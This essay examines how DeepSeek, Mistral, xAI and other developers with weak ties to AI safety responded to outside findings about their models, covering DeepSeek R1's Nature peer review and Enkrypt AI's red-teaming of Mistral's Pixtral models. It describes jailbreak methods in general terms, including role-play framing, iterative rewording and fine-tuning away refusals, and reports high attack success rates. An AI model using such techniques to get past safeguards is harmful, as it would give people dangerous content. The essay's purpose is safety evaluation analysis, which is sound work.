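# How DeepSeek, Mistral and other developers with weak ties to AI safety responded to outside findings about their models

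## What counts as a response, and how to tell whether it lasted

Companies that build advanced AI models usually test them for dangerous behaviour before release. Many publish some of the results in a system card (or model card), a document that describes the model and sometimes reports safety tests. This practice developed in a fairly small community of AI safety researchers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, a handful of non-profits and, later, government institutes. Some capable developers are mostly outside that community, most clearly DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. A weakly tied developer, as the term is used here, is a company that builds advanced models but has few staff, funding or institutional links with that community.

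An outside finding is a test result or documented fault in a model that someone other than its developer publishes or reports. It is hard to tell whether a finding changes what the developer does next, because a company can respond with almost no effort, and can also do a good deal of work without telling anyone.

### Which developers, and who tests them

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sent each a survey. The table shows the Institute's findings for the five companies with the thinnest safety records, with Anthropic for contrast.

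| Developer and model | Published safety framework | Answered the survey | Dangerous capability tests reported | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | No | No | None | No public mention |
| Mistral Large 3 | No | No | None | No public mention |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | None | No public mention |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | No | Yes | Evaluations, but no details | None, by its own account |
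| xAI Grok 4.1 | Yes | No | Biology, chemistry, hacking, deception | System card does not specify |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Biology, chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming | Yes, by the UK AI Security Institute |

I would put more weight on these entries than on the Institute's overall grades, which were F for Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. Answering the Institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it loses marks. The grade therefore partly measures the company's tie to AI safety, which it might seem to explain.

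The table also shows why the label is a matter of degree. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI joined other developers in promising to disclose what their models can do and how they assess the risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, advises it. Yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 with no system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Z.ai has no safety framework, but it answered the survey, and under its earlier name, Zhipu, it was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul promises at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Companies far from Silicon Valley can also have stronger formal ties than DeepSeek or Mistral. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers the policies of the South Korean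 firm Naver and the Emirati firm G42 but lists neither DeepSeek nor Mistral.

Four kinds of outsiders examine models from developers with weak ties to AI safety. Journal reviewers can ask for safety tests as a condition of publication, as they did with DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model in *Nature*. Security companies publish reports on models, such as one on Mistral's Pixtral, and have a commercial interest in finding faults because they often sell testing or protection. Non-profit researchers such as FAR.AI try to get around models' refusals and write up the results. Governments also run evaluations. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, presented the work as a response to a White House plan that directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, so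 CAISI also has a stake in the results.

CAISI also tests American models, but with earlier access. The Future of Life Institute records that CAISI and its British counterpart examined early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the company supplied before release. Such testing can alert a developer to a fault while there is still time to fix it. The Institute found no public mention of similar testing for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral Large 3. Outsiders generally find faults in those models after release, when publicity is their main leverage.

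### Refusing to help and being unable to help

A safeguard test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, including when users try to get around its refusals. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to write fake sick notes. A tester asks for one outright, then asks for one as a prop for a school play, and counts the refusals. The second request is a simple jailbreak, an input written to make a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse.

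A dangerous capability test measures whether a model could give real help with serious harm, such as weapons or cyberattacks, even if it normally refuses. NIST describes one example, a benchmark that CAISI built from 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. In each puzzle, the solver breaks into a deliberately faulty program to recover a hidden string, called the flag, and the tester counts the flags recovered. The test harms no real system, but an attacker would need much the same skill.

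A refusal counts as a success in a safeguard test, but it spoils a capability test because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Careful testers therefore run capability tests on versions of the model with refusals reduced or removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all did this for some of their capability tests.

If a security company shows that a model gives dangerous instructions in response to clever prompts, the developer can train it to refuse more often and publish the better refusal rate without learning whether the instructions would have helped anyone. A test of a dangerous skill counts as risk assessment only if the developer draws a conclusion about danger from the score. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding vulnerabilities in real software, and the Institute judged the figure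 unrelated to risk assessment. By contrast, Anthropic used the same benchmark as part of its assessment of Opus 4.7's cyber risk.

### Five levels of response

A developer's reaction to an outside finding can fall at any of five levels:

1. **No reply.** xAI did not answer *Fortune*'s questions about whether a system card for Grok 4 existed.
2. **A public statement.** xAI apologised for the antisemitic remarks that an earlier version of Grok had made.
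3. **A fix to the hosted service.** Grok 4 had been searching the web for its own surname and for Musk's opinions, so xAI changed its prompts (the standing instructions that the company gives the model) and posted the details on GitHub.
4. **Published safety tests of the model in question.** DeepSeek included safety tests of R1 in its *Nature* publication.
5. **The same tests repeated on later models.** xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 compares its biology results with Grok 4's.

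The first three examples come from Nolan's report and the last from the Future of Life Institute. Four of the five involve one company, which helps show that developers don't move through these levels in order. xAI was silent on one question in the same month that it publicly repaired a fault. A company can also be at different levels for different kinds of test, for example by repeating its safeguard tests with every model while publishing nothing on dangerous capabilities. Each case needs two readings.

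Only the fifth level, lasting internal testing, concerns whether a change lasted. It requires a developer to repeat safety testing on later models without a new outside prompt for each one. A company that tests three models in a row, each time because a different group of critics embarrassed it, does not meet this standard. xAI's single repeat, a few months after a public dispute over its missing system card, is weak evidence either way.

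### How far a fix can reach

The repair to Grok 4 worked for every user at once because xAI ran the model on its own servers. Many of the models discussed here, including DeepSeek's, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. The developer cannot repair copies already released or make people install an improved version. A company that hosts a model can monitor use, limit it, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists similar controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over each copy that someone downloads. Platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Determined users can still find a copy elsewhere.

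*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two releases. The first was a hosted model, in which outside evaluation after release found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The second was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed.

One common remedy is an external risk control, a filter outside the model that screens requests and answers. Whoever hosts the model must run it. A developer can publish the filter with the weights, but anyone running the model can easily switch it off. The refusals built into the model are only somewhat harder to remove. Users can do it by fine-tuning, a short round of further training, and people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards disabled this way.

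If users can strip out a model's refusals, capability tests matter more than refusal tests, because a refusal rate describes the model as released, while the harm depends on what the model can do once the refusals are gone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats worst-case capability tests, on versions that testers have deliberately fine-tuned for misuse, as a necessary step before an open release. On that view, a developer of open-weight models that responds to a finding only by improving refusals has addressed the less important part of it.

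Open weights let outsiders audit a model without anyone's permission. They also mean the developer can make a lasting repair to the model itself only in its next release.

### Three checks

A change that follows a finding may not be a result of it. The finding's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the finding. Nobody can observe that directly, but three checks help estimate it.

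The first thing to check is what the developer did before the finding. If a company had already published refusal tests for its two previous models, a third set after a critical report is little evidence that it was responding to the report. Checking this requires dates, which are often missing. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, relays a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had completed an internal evaluation of frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, so it could have preceded the outside findings about DeepSeek's models or been prompted by them.

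A developer may also have acted for reasons other than an outside finding, most obviously because the law required it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Chinese regulations require security assessments before a service launches and specify what a model must refuse. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with weapons. If that is right, Chinese law is a plausible explanation for a Chinese company's safeguard tests but a weak one for its dangerous capability tests.

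The last check is whether the change appears in the next release. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that an older, publicly known way to bypass a DeepSeek model's refusals worked unmodified on the newer V4-Pro, so DeepSeek had not fixed that weakness.

Passing this check on the original fault is not quite enough, though. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of audits of commercial face recognition, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between demographic groups in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited both companies. Both had updated their products after the results came out. The study concludes that outside audits may push companies to improve only on the tasks the audits cover. It concerns two companies and a different technology, so it cannot show that AI developers do the same, but it is a good reason to check the next release for related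 faults as well as the original one.

### Unpublished testing

The main limit on all of this evidence is that outsiders cannot tell unpublished testing from no testing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its own index has this problem, because companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. "None" in the table above means that the company reported no tests.

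xAI is an example. After the criticism of Grok 4, Hendrycks wrote that the company had in fact run dangerous capability tests on the model, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wondered publicly which tests they were and whether xAI had done them properly. Nolan's report contains nothing that would settle the question. Hendrycks was in a position to know, and he also advised the company he was defending.

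Silence from Chinese developers is even weaker evidence of inaction. Sarah Sun, who runs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, told Chang and Hsiao's publication or its source that American companies publish risk assessments partly because this helps them raise money, whereas Chinese companies avoid publicising risks that could make their models harder to sell to regulators and investors. DeepSeek might well publish the same documents whether it had tested its models thoroughly or not at all.

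If a developer publishes tests of several models in a row, outsiders can conclude that it kept testing, as far as they trust its account. If it publishes none, they can hardly ever conclude that it stopped, because it may have tested privately. For safeguards, outsiders can partly get around this by testing the next model themselves. If an old jailbreak still works, any private testing either missed it or did not lead to a repair. Outsiders can also measure a model's dangerous capabilities, but the results don't show whether the developer ever measured them.

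## Peer review and the safety tests in DeepSeek's R1 paper

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It published safety tests of the model nearly eight months later, on 17 September, in a paper that referees for *Nature* had reviewed in the meantime. The referees had more influence over DeepSeek than a security company or a journalist has, because DeepSeek wanted the paper published. It is less clear whether they led DeepSeek to run the tests or only to publish them.

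### From preprint to journal

DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the paper, explained the method in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The model makes, say, 15 attempts at a maths problem, and the training process rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

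The preprint also contained a short passage on safety. DeepSeek wrote that it had added a further stage of reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and less harmful, and that it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the written-out reasoning. Harm is harder to score than a maths answer. Emma Jordan, who studies reinforcement learning at the University of Pittsburgh, told Science News that rewards suit maths and code, where anyone can verify the answer, better than human preferences, which are subjective. To run this stage, DeepSeek must have had some way of scoring harmful answers, but it published no scores.

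Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grade AI companies on how much they disclose. Their *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, gave DeepSeek no credit for evaluating R1's risks and publishing the results at release. It also gave no credit for naming outside testers who had seen the model before release, or for stating a level of risk at which DeepSeek would hold a model back. DeepSeek upgraded R1 in May 2025, and its change log for that version listed gains in maths, coding and web design and fewer hallucinations (confident false statements), but no safety results.

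By then, or at some point before September, DeepSeek had submitted the paper to *Nature*. The journal's editors send submissions to specialists for comment, and decide whether to publish after the authors respond and revise. The fullest account of R1's review is *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a story by Elizabeth Gibney, a reporter at *Nature* itself, that Scientific American reprinted. Gibney wrote that, in response to the referees, the DeepSeek team toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of data the model was trained on and its safety. She did not say how many of the comments concerned safety or whether any referee asked for a particular test.

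By the time the paper appeared, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models. The review came too late to change the copies people had already downloaded, though it could change what DeepSeek wrote about R1.

### What a referee can get

A developer can ignore a fault that a security company publishes, but if a referee tells the editors that its paper isn't ready, it has to respond or risk losing the publication. Passing peer review evidently mattered to DeepSeek's admirers in China. According to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study*, Chinese social media users celebrated DeepSeek as the first company of its kind to do so.

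The dispute over OpenAI's data shows the difference this makes. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model would have included some AI-generated material. These statements became public in documents released with the paper. DeepSeek was much less forthcoming with people who had nothing to offer it. It did not respond when Science News asked for comment on the paper, and according to Chang and Hsiao, reporters who asked about its private risk testing got no answer either.

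The referees could not check everything DeepSeek told them. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be 100% sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's outputs. He was fairly confident that it had not, because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and found that it probably worked well enough without them. Safety results are also hard for referees to check, because they see the reported numbers but do not watch the tests being run. Anyone can partly make up for this with R1, whose weights are open, by downloading the model and rerunning public benchmarks on it.

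The referees also could not get everything they might have wanted. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, which remains one of the main complaints about the paper. The company chose to submit R1, and a developer with no interest in journal publication does not have to go through peer review. As far as Gibney could tell, R1 was the first major language model to be peer reviewed. *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), an editorial Nature ran the day after the paper, argues that peer review is good for AI models, a conclusion in which the journal has an obvious interest. Nature's influence over DeepSeek ended when it published the paper, so it had no say in what the company tested or disclosed for later models.

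### The tests DeepSeek added

Security Boulevard gave the most detailed press account of the safety tests. DeepSeek used public benchmarks and its own test questions to test both R1 and V3, the December 2024 model on which it built R1.

On the public benchmarks, both DeepSeek models did slightly better than rivals such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Each benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so outsiders can repeat the comparison. The size of the lead is hard to judge from Security Boulevard's report, which gave no scores. It also did not say whether R1 had an external filter running. If it did, the result applies to DeepSeek's hosted service rather than the model that people download. The result would be a good deal more impressive if R1 achieved it without the filter.

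The filter made a difference in DeepSeek's in-house tests. The company put 1,120 of its own safety questions to R1 and judged the model "relatively unsafe" with these external risk controls switched off. In such a test, the tester runs the same questions with the filter on and off, and the difference in harmful answers measures how much of the safety comes from the filter. With 1,120 questions, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would usually score between about 8% and 12%, so chance has only a small effect on the score. The choice of questions, which DeepSeek made itself, has a much larger effect. CRFM found no code or prompts that would let outsiders reproduce an evaluation of R1's risks.

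This result is the most informative of the three and the least flattering to DeepSeek, because anyone who downloads R1 gets the configuration that DeepSeek rated relatively unsafe. DeepSeek therefore advised developers who build on open models to add comparable protections.

DeepSeek also tested models with jailbreaks, and all of them, including Qwen2.5 from its Chinese competitor Alibaba, gave harmful answers at "significantly increased rates." Security Boulevard added that the open models, R1 and Qwen2.5, were particularly vulnerable. DeepSeek's researchers conceded in the paper that open release brings a risk of misuse. Liang Wenfeng, the company's chief executive, oversaw the work, so the concession reflects more than the views of a few scientists.

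It is fair to point out that every model fails under jailbreaks, but the point also suits DeepSeek. Seven months earlier, Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, had reported that outside researchers got past DeepSeek's safeguards every time they tried. Comparing R1 with its competitors makes it look like one case of an industry-wide weakness. Whether that is accurate depends on how much worse R1 did than the others, and the reported phrase "significantly increased rates" could describe a small difference or a large one.

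It is also unclear which version of R1 was tested. Security Boulevard called the tested models DeepSeek's latest, but it also described R1 as the model released in January, and DeepSeek had upgraded R1 in May. If the January date is right, the published results apply to a model that DeepSeek had since replaced in its own service, though they still apply to copies that people downloaded before the upgrade.

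### No test of dangerous capabilities

As the press described them, the benchmarks, in-house questions and jailbreaks all measure how often R1 gives an answer it should have withheld, so none of them was a dangerous capability test. Switching off the external filter makes the in-house test more realistic for an open-weight model, but doesn't change what it measures.

Chinese researchers were testing models for dangerous capabilities at about the same time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives results for seven areas of "frontier" risk, meaning risk of very severe harm from the most advanced models, including strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication and collusion. Self-replication tests measure whether a model can copy itself to another machine without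 human oversight, which a refusal rate does not show. The laboratory's research covered two DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and the upgraded R1, and Chang and Hsiao wrote that it warned of self-replication. By September 2025, outsiders had therefore tested DeepSeek's models for at least one dangerous capability and published their findings, while DeepSeek had published no such results.

DeepSeek's list of risks may explain the gap. CRFM gave the company credit for disclosing the risks it considered, which were hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination. The list omits weapons, loss of control over a model and, unless "data security" covers them, cyberattacks. Safety benchmarks and in-house questions are a reasonable way to test for most of the listed risks. There is no sign that the referees persuaded DeepSeek to add others. Judging by their public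 comments, they were more interested in how R1 reasons and where its training data came from.

### What referees and outside scientists made of it

Tunstall called the publication "a very welcome precedent". He said that unless companies share much of this process publicly, it becomes very hard to judge whether their systems pose risks. His employer hosts R1 and thousands of other open models, so he has a professional stake in companies being open, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Kambhampati said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve on its work. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University who was not involved in the review, thought that other companies should do the same.

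Praise for the openness of the process was not approval of the safety tests, which none of the three commented on. Kambhampati was also not fully satisfied with the treatment of his own subject. DeepSeek had reduced its human-sounding language during review, but he told Science News that people had overly anthropomorphised the outputs of such models. DeepSeek's researchers still treated phrases such as "aha moment" in R1's working as signs of self-reflection. Kambhampati objected that the training method rewards every step that precedes a correct answer, including detours and dead ends, so it is a mistake to conclude that the model has learned a sound process. A referee's central objection led to only a partial change in the text, so it would be surprising if comments on a side issue had led to a thorough change in how the company tests.

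The most direct criticism of the safety tests came later, from Huimin Peng of Guilin Medical University, who reviewed the R1 paper in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* and listed "limited safety evaluations" among its faults in the abstract. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, an essay about writing the review, Peng was more generous and called the safety evaluation very thorough, but objected that all of it is static testing, whereas real malicious users look for new ways to attack a model. Peng also objected that the R1 paper says almost nothing about where the training data came from, despite 83 pages of supplementary material, and never discusses who is responsible when the model produces something harmful.

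Peng is right that the tests are static, even though they include jailbreaks. The tester applies a fixed list of known jailbreaks to every model and counts the failures. A real attacker tries one trick, looks at the refusal, changes a few words and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. A model can resist everything on the list and still fail on the fifth variation of a trick that isn't on it. DeepSeek's jailbreak figures are therefore better read as a minimum than as an estimate of what a determined user would achieve.

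Kambhampati told Science News that a static benchmark cannot accurately measure reasoning, because the model may have seen the answers during training. He was talking about maths problems, but the worry also applies to safety, since a company could train a model to refuse the published questions while it still answers reworded versions. DeepSeek's in-house questions are less exposed to this problem if the company kept them out of training, but outsiders can't see them and so can't check the result.

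Static tests are still worth running. The jailbreak that FAR.AI later used on DeepSeek's V4-Pro was old and publicly known, so a fixed list of known attacks could have caught it. That failure had less to do with the testing method than with whether anyone reran the test and acted on the result.

Peng proposed a template for disclosing training data and a framework that would extend safety assessment to accountability and ethics. Peng's essay mentions no reply from DeepSeek. The company is no more obliged to answer a commentary published after the paper than to answer a security company's blog post.

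### Did review produce the tests?

The dates are one reason to think DeepSeek ran the safety tests for the paper. It published no risk evaluation with R1 in January or with the upgrade in May, but it published several in September, after referees' comments had led it to add material on safety. Another reason is that the tests compare R1 with competitors such as GPT-4o. A company has little need for that comparison when deciding whether its own model is safe enough to release, but readers of a scientific paper expect it, and DeepSeek had already compared R1 with other models on maths and coding in the preprint. DeepSeek probably ran at least the comparisons for the paper.

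Peer review may only have brought existing work into print. The harmlessness stage in the preprint required some way to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The external risk controls were part of a working service, and it is hard to build a filter without testing it on the requests it is meant to catch. Chinese rules also require a security assessment before a public service launches. DeepSeek therefore probably had a large bank of test questions for one or more of these purposes well before any referee read the paper, and the 1,120 questions may be all or part of that bank. If so, DeepSeek already knew roughly what would be in the table that the referees obtained.

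DeepSeek may also have included the jailbreak tests on its own initiative, because it knew that critics would look for them. The jailbreak reports of February 2025 had embarrassed the company in public, and tests in which every company's model does badly would be a natural response. Gibney's account links the safety clarifications to the referees' comments in general, which suggests that the referees raised the subject, but it does not rule out that DeepSeek wanted to answer its critics as well.

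The evidence that peer review led DeepSeek to publish safety results for R1 is strong. DeepSeek had passed up two earlier chances to do so, and no other outside party is known to have obtained such results from it in those eight months. The evidence that review led to the testing itself is weaker. DeepSeek probably made the comparisons with rivals partly for the paper, but it probably would have measured harmful answers anyway, because it could hardly have trained and filtered the model without doing so. Nothing suggests that the review led to any test of dangerous capabilities.

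### The private frontier-risk evaluation

The unpublished frontier-risk evaluation that Chang and Hsiao reported in the same month complicates this. Its scope and timing are unknown, and even its subject is uncertain. Chang and Hsiao described it once as an evaluation of "frontier risk" and elsewhere as an assessment of risks to public safety and social stability. The first phrase suggests dangerous capabilities like those the Shanghai laboratory tested. The second could mean the same, but it could also mean rumours, incitement and other forbidden content, which Chinese companies have to control anyway. China's internet regulator had also recently updated its AI safety framework with an explicit warning that AI might escape human control and seek outside resources to replicate itself. A company that reads such documents closely would have a reason to investigate self-replication even without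 prompting from the journal's reviewers.

If the evaluation did cover dangerous capabilities and DeepSeek finished it before the paper went to press, then DeepSeek had two sets of safety results and published only the one about refusals. That would fit Sarah Sun's account of why Chinese companies keep quiet about risks. It would also mean that the referees either missed the more important results or failed to get them, and that the safety section in *Nature* is a poor guide to how much testing DeepSeek does.

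If the evaluation instead came after the referees' comments, it might owe something to them. But the February criticism and the regulator's framework are at least as plausible as causes, since neither the referees' public remarks nor the published tests dealt with frontier risks. Or the evaluation may have been a modest exercise in content control that sounded grander after two newspapers had reported it. The report establishes very little about what DeepSeek tested, but it weakens any inference from the fact that the paper doesn't discuss dangerous capabilities.

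## A security company's report and Mistral's reply

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI security tools, had no leverage over Mistral comparable to the referees' power to delay DeepSeek's publication. On 8 May 2025 it published tests of two Mistral models and reported that they were 60 times more likely than leading American models to produce text about the sexual exploitation of children. Mistral promised in a press statement to study the results. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, later published Mistral's own account of its child-safety testing in the preceding year, so the statement can be compared with what the company was already doing.

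### What Enkrypt tested

The two models, Pixtral-12B and Pixtral-Large (25.02), accept images and text and reply in text. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Mistral Red Teaming Report* (2025) describes a red-teaming exercise, a deliberate attack on a system to find its faults. Enkrypt prepared 500 prompts on the sexual exploitation of children and 200 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and converted each into an image paired with text. People helped review the answers. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer. Enkrypt compared the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

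Across the two Mistral models, 68% of the prompts drew unsafe answers, rising to 90% for prompts about weapons. Enkrypt published only a few sample answers and blacked out the harmful parts, but the remaining text makes it clear that both models complied with a request about grooming a child and another about a nerve agent. Some answers included a note that the information was for education and prevention, but this would not have stopped anyone from misusing it.

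These rates come from jailbreaks, and direct requests might have led to more refusals. The rates also depend on what the reviewers counted as failures. In the child-safety tests, they looked for implicit compliance, suggestive language and failure to disengage. These criteria are broad, and an answer that discussed a crime to warn parents about it could conceivably have counted as a failure. Because the samples are redacted, readers can't judge how often that happened.

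Both halves of the study test safeguards, but the grooming half measures harm more directly. A text that coaches an adult in grooming a child is harmful as soon as the model writes it, even if it is technically inaccurate. Weapons instructions are dangerous only if they work and the reader could not easily have found them elsewhere. Enkrypt called the weapons answers highly detailed, and its reviewers considered their quality, but it did not say whether any reviewer was qualified to judge if the instructions would work. The 90% figure is good evidence that the Pixtral models rarely refused, but much weaker evidence that they would have helped anyone build a weapon.

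### How "60 times" depends on a handful of answers

A ratio comparing how often two models answer harmful requests is very sensitive to the smaller number, and the safer model gives fewer answers to count as it improves. Suppose testers put 1,000 harmful requests to two models, and model A answers 600 while model B answers 10. A is then 60 times as likely to answer. If B had answered 20, A would be only 30 times as likely to answer, although A would be just as unsafe and B would still have refused 98% of the requests. A would also be 60 times as likely to answer if it answered 60 requests and B answered one, but it would then have refused 94% of them, which is fairly good protection.

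Enkrypt's other figures allow a rough estimate of how many child-safety prompts the rivals failed. Even if Pixtral-Large had given an unsafe answer to all 500, a rival with one sixtieth of that rate would have failed on only eight, and the real number was probably lower. If the 68% is an average over all 700 prompts, and the rate on weapons was 90%, the Mistral models failed on about 59% of the child-safety prompts. If it is a plain average of the two categories, they failed on about 46%. Either way, the rivals would have failed on four or five of the 500. On another 500 similar prompts, a rival might easily have failed twice, or nine times, and the headline ratio would then have been anywhere from about 25 to about 150.

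Enkrypt's weapons figure has the same problem. The report's summary page put the Mistral models at 40 times the rate of their rivals, the detailed results put Pixtral-Large at 18 times, and the company publicised a range of 18 to 40. Against a rate of 90%, a multiple of 18 means that a rival answered about ten of the 200 prompts, and a multiple of 40 means that it answered four or five. The gap may therefore reflect a difference of five or six answers, or it may come from loose editing. The report names Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, in some places and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in others, and in one passage it lists the weapons test's subjects as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

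Enkrypt also compared different kinds of product. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are available only as hosted services, so any external filters that OpenAI and Anthropic ran would have counted in their favour. Enkrypt reached Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, and Pixtral-12B through Mistral's own. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between services, because it would get the filters too, but it is a less fair way to judge how well Mistral trained its models.

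None of this helps Mistral much. A model that fails on roughly half of a set of child-safety prompts is far worse than one that fails on about 1%, whether the exact multiple is 30 or 100. The 68% and 90% figures don't depend on a comparison with any rival, and those are the ones I would keep from the study.

### What Enkrypt sells

Enkrypt's platform detects, removes and monitors risks in AI systems. The report ends with a checklist of recommended measures, including further safety training on red-teaming data, continuous automated testing, filters and monitoring, and an invitation to contact the company. Enkrypt later used the Pixtral figures to promote its recorded webcast *Multimodal AI*, which includes a short product demonstration.

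A security company has a motive to pick models that will do badly, to count doubtful answers as failures and to lead with the largest number. There are signs that Enkrypt AI did at least the first and last. In its press release, Enkrypt AI (2025) acknowledged that any model that handles both images and text can have such risks, and explained that it had focused on two popular models from Mistral. It led its findings with the 60-times figure and did not mention the 68%. The release compared Mistral's models with two of the most heavily safeguarded products on the market, but not with other developers' open-weight models, which might have done as badly.

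Enkrypt's commercial motive does not mean the answers were made up, though. Mistral could easily rerun such tests on its own models and had good reason to contest a false claim about child abuse, but its press statement did not dispute the figures. Pixtral-12B is open-weight, so anyone can also check the general finding with their own prompts. Enkrypt kept its prompts private, which was responsible, but it means outsiders can't repeat the study exactly and have to trust the company on the precise percentages.

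### Mistral's statement and Thorn's

Pascale Davies's Euronews article *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* quoted a reply from an unnamed Mistral spokesperson, who said the company had "a zero tolerance policy on child safety". The spokesperson called red teaming for this kind of weakness essential, and said Mistral was "partnering with Thorn on the topic" and would examine the report's results in detail.

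A Thorn spokesperson told Euronews that Thorn was not working with Mistral on any red teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions. This does not quite contradict Mistral's statement. Mistral had joined a Thorn initiative the year before, in which AI companies promised to guard against the sexual exploitation of children, and its spokesperson might well have called that a partnership "on the topic". But anyone who read only Mistral's statement would have concluded that Thorn's experts were already attacking Mistral's models to find the weaknesses that Enkrypt had found.

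Mistral's quoted reply also addressed only child safety, not weapons, where Enkrypt had reported a higher failure rate. A child-safety partner could not have helped much with the weapons half of the study.

Mistral promised to examine the results but set no date and did not commit to publishing anything, so it could have kept the promise without anyone outside the company knowing. On the scale of responses from silence to repeated testing, the reply was a public statement. Amazon, which hosted Pixtral-Large, responded similarly and stressed collaboration on safety measures, according to IT Edge News.

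### What Mistral did after criticism in 2023

Mistral had faced this kind of criticism before, over its first model, Mistral 7B, which it released in 2023 by posting a link to a file-sharing network. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then published a list of 178 questions with the model's answers, and 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* combined his list with the outlet's own tests. The model readily discussed the supposed benefits of ethnic cleansing and gave instructions for suicide and murder. It refused some questions about violence but answered similar ones.

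Röttger mainly objected that Mistral had not mentioned safety when it released the model. He reasoned that the company had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them. He thought that if Mistral had meant to release an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start.

After Röttger posted the answers, Mistral added a passage to the release page saying that the version of the model tuned to follow instructions was a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism, and that the company looked forward to working with the community on guardrails. 404 Media found the change by comparing the page with an archived copy. Mistral also made a similar addition to the model's Hugging Face page after the release. Mistral did not immediately answer 404 Media's request for comment.

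The criticism probably caused the edit, given the timing, although Mistral could have noticed the omission on its own. The added warning was useful to businesses that might otherwise have let customers use the model, but it contained no test results, and the model itself stayed the same.

In 2023 Mistral changed a document without explaining itself to the press, but in 2025 it spoke to the press and promised an examination whose results it might never publish. By then it had government contracts, a valuation of €6 billion and a signed promise on child safety, so silence would have done it more harm. Mistral had also been more relaxed about harmful output in its early days. When it released Mistral 7B, it described community-backed development as the surest way to fight "censorship and bias", and argued that open models would help public institutions and companies find flaws in AI systems.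 Enkrypt's study was the kind of outside audit that Mistral had said it wanted.

### What Mistral was already doing about child safety

Thorn asks the companies in its initiative to report on their progress. Its fourth public report, *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), covers April 2024 to April 2025, the year just before Enkrypt's study. The report relies on a survey of the companies and some follow-up interviews, and Thorn did not audit the answers. It appeared in about October 2025, so Mistral may have written some of its answers after Enkrypt's study came out, but Mistral does not mention Enkrypt or the Pixtral models by name in any of them.

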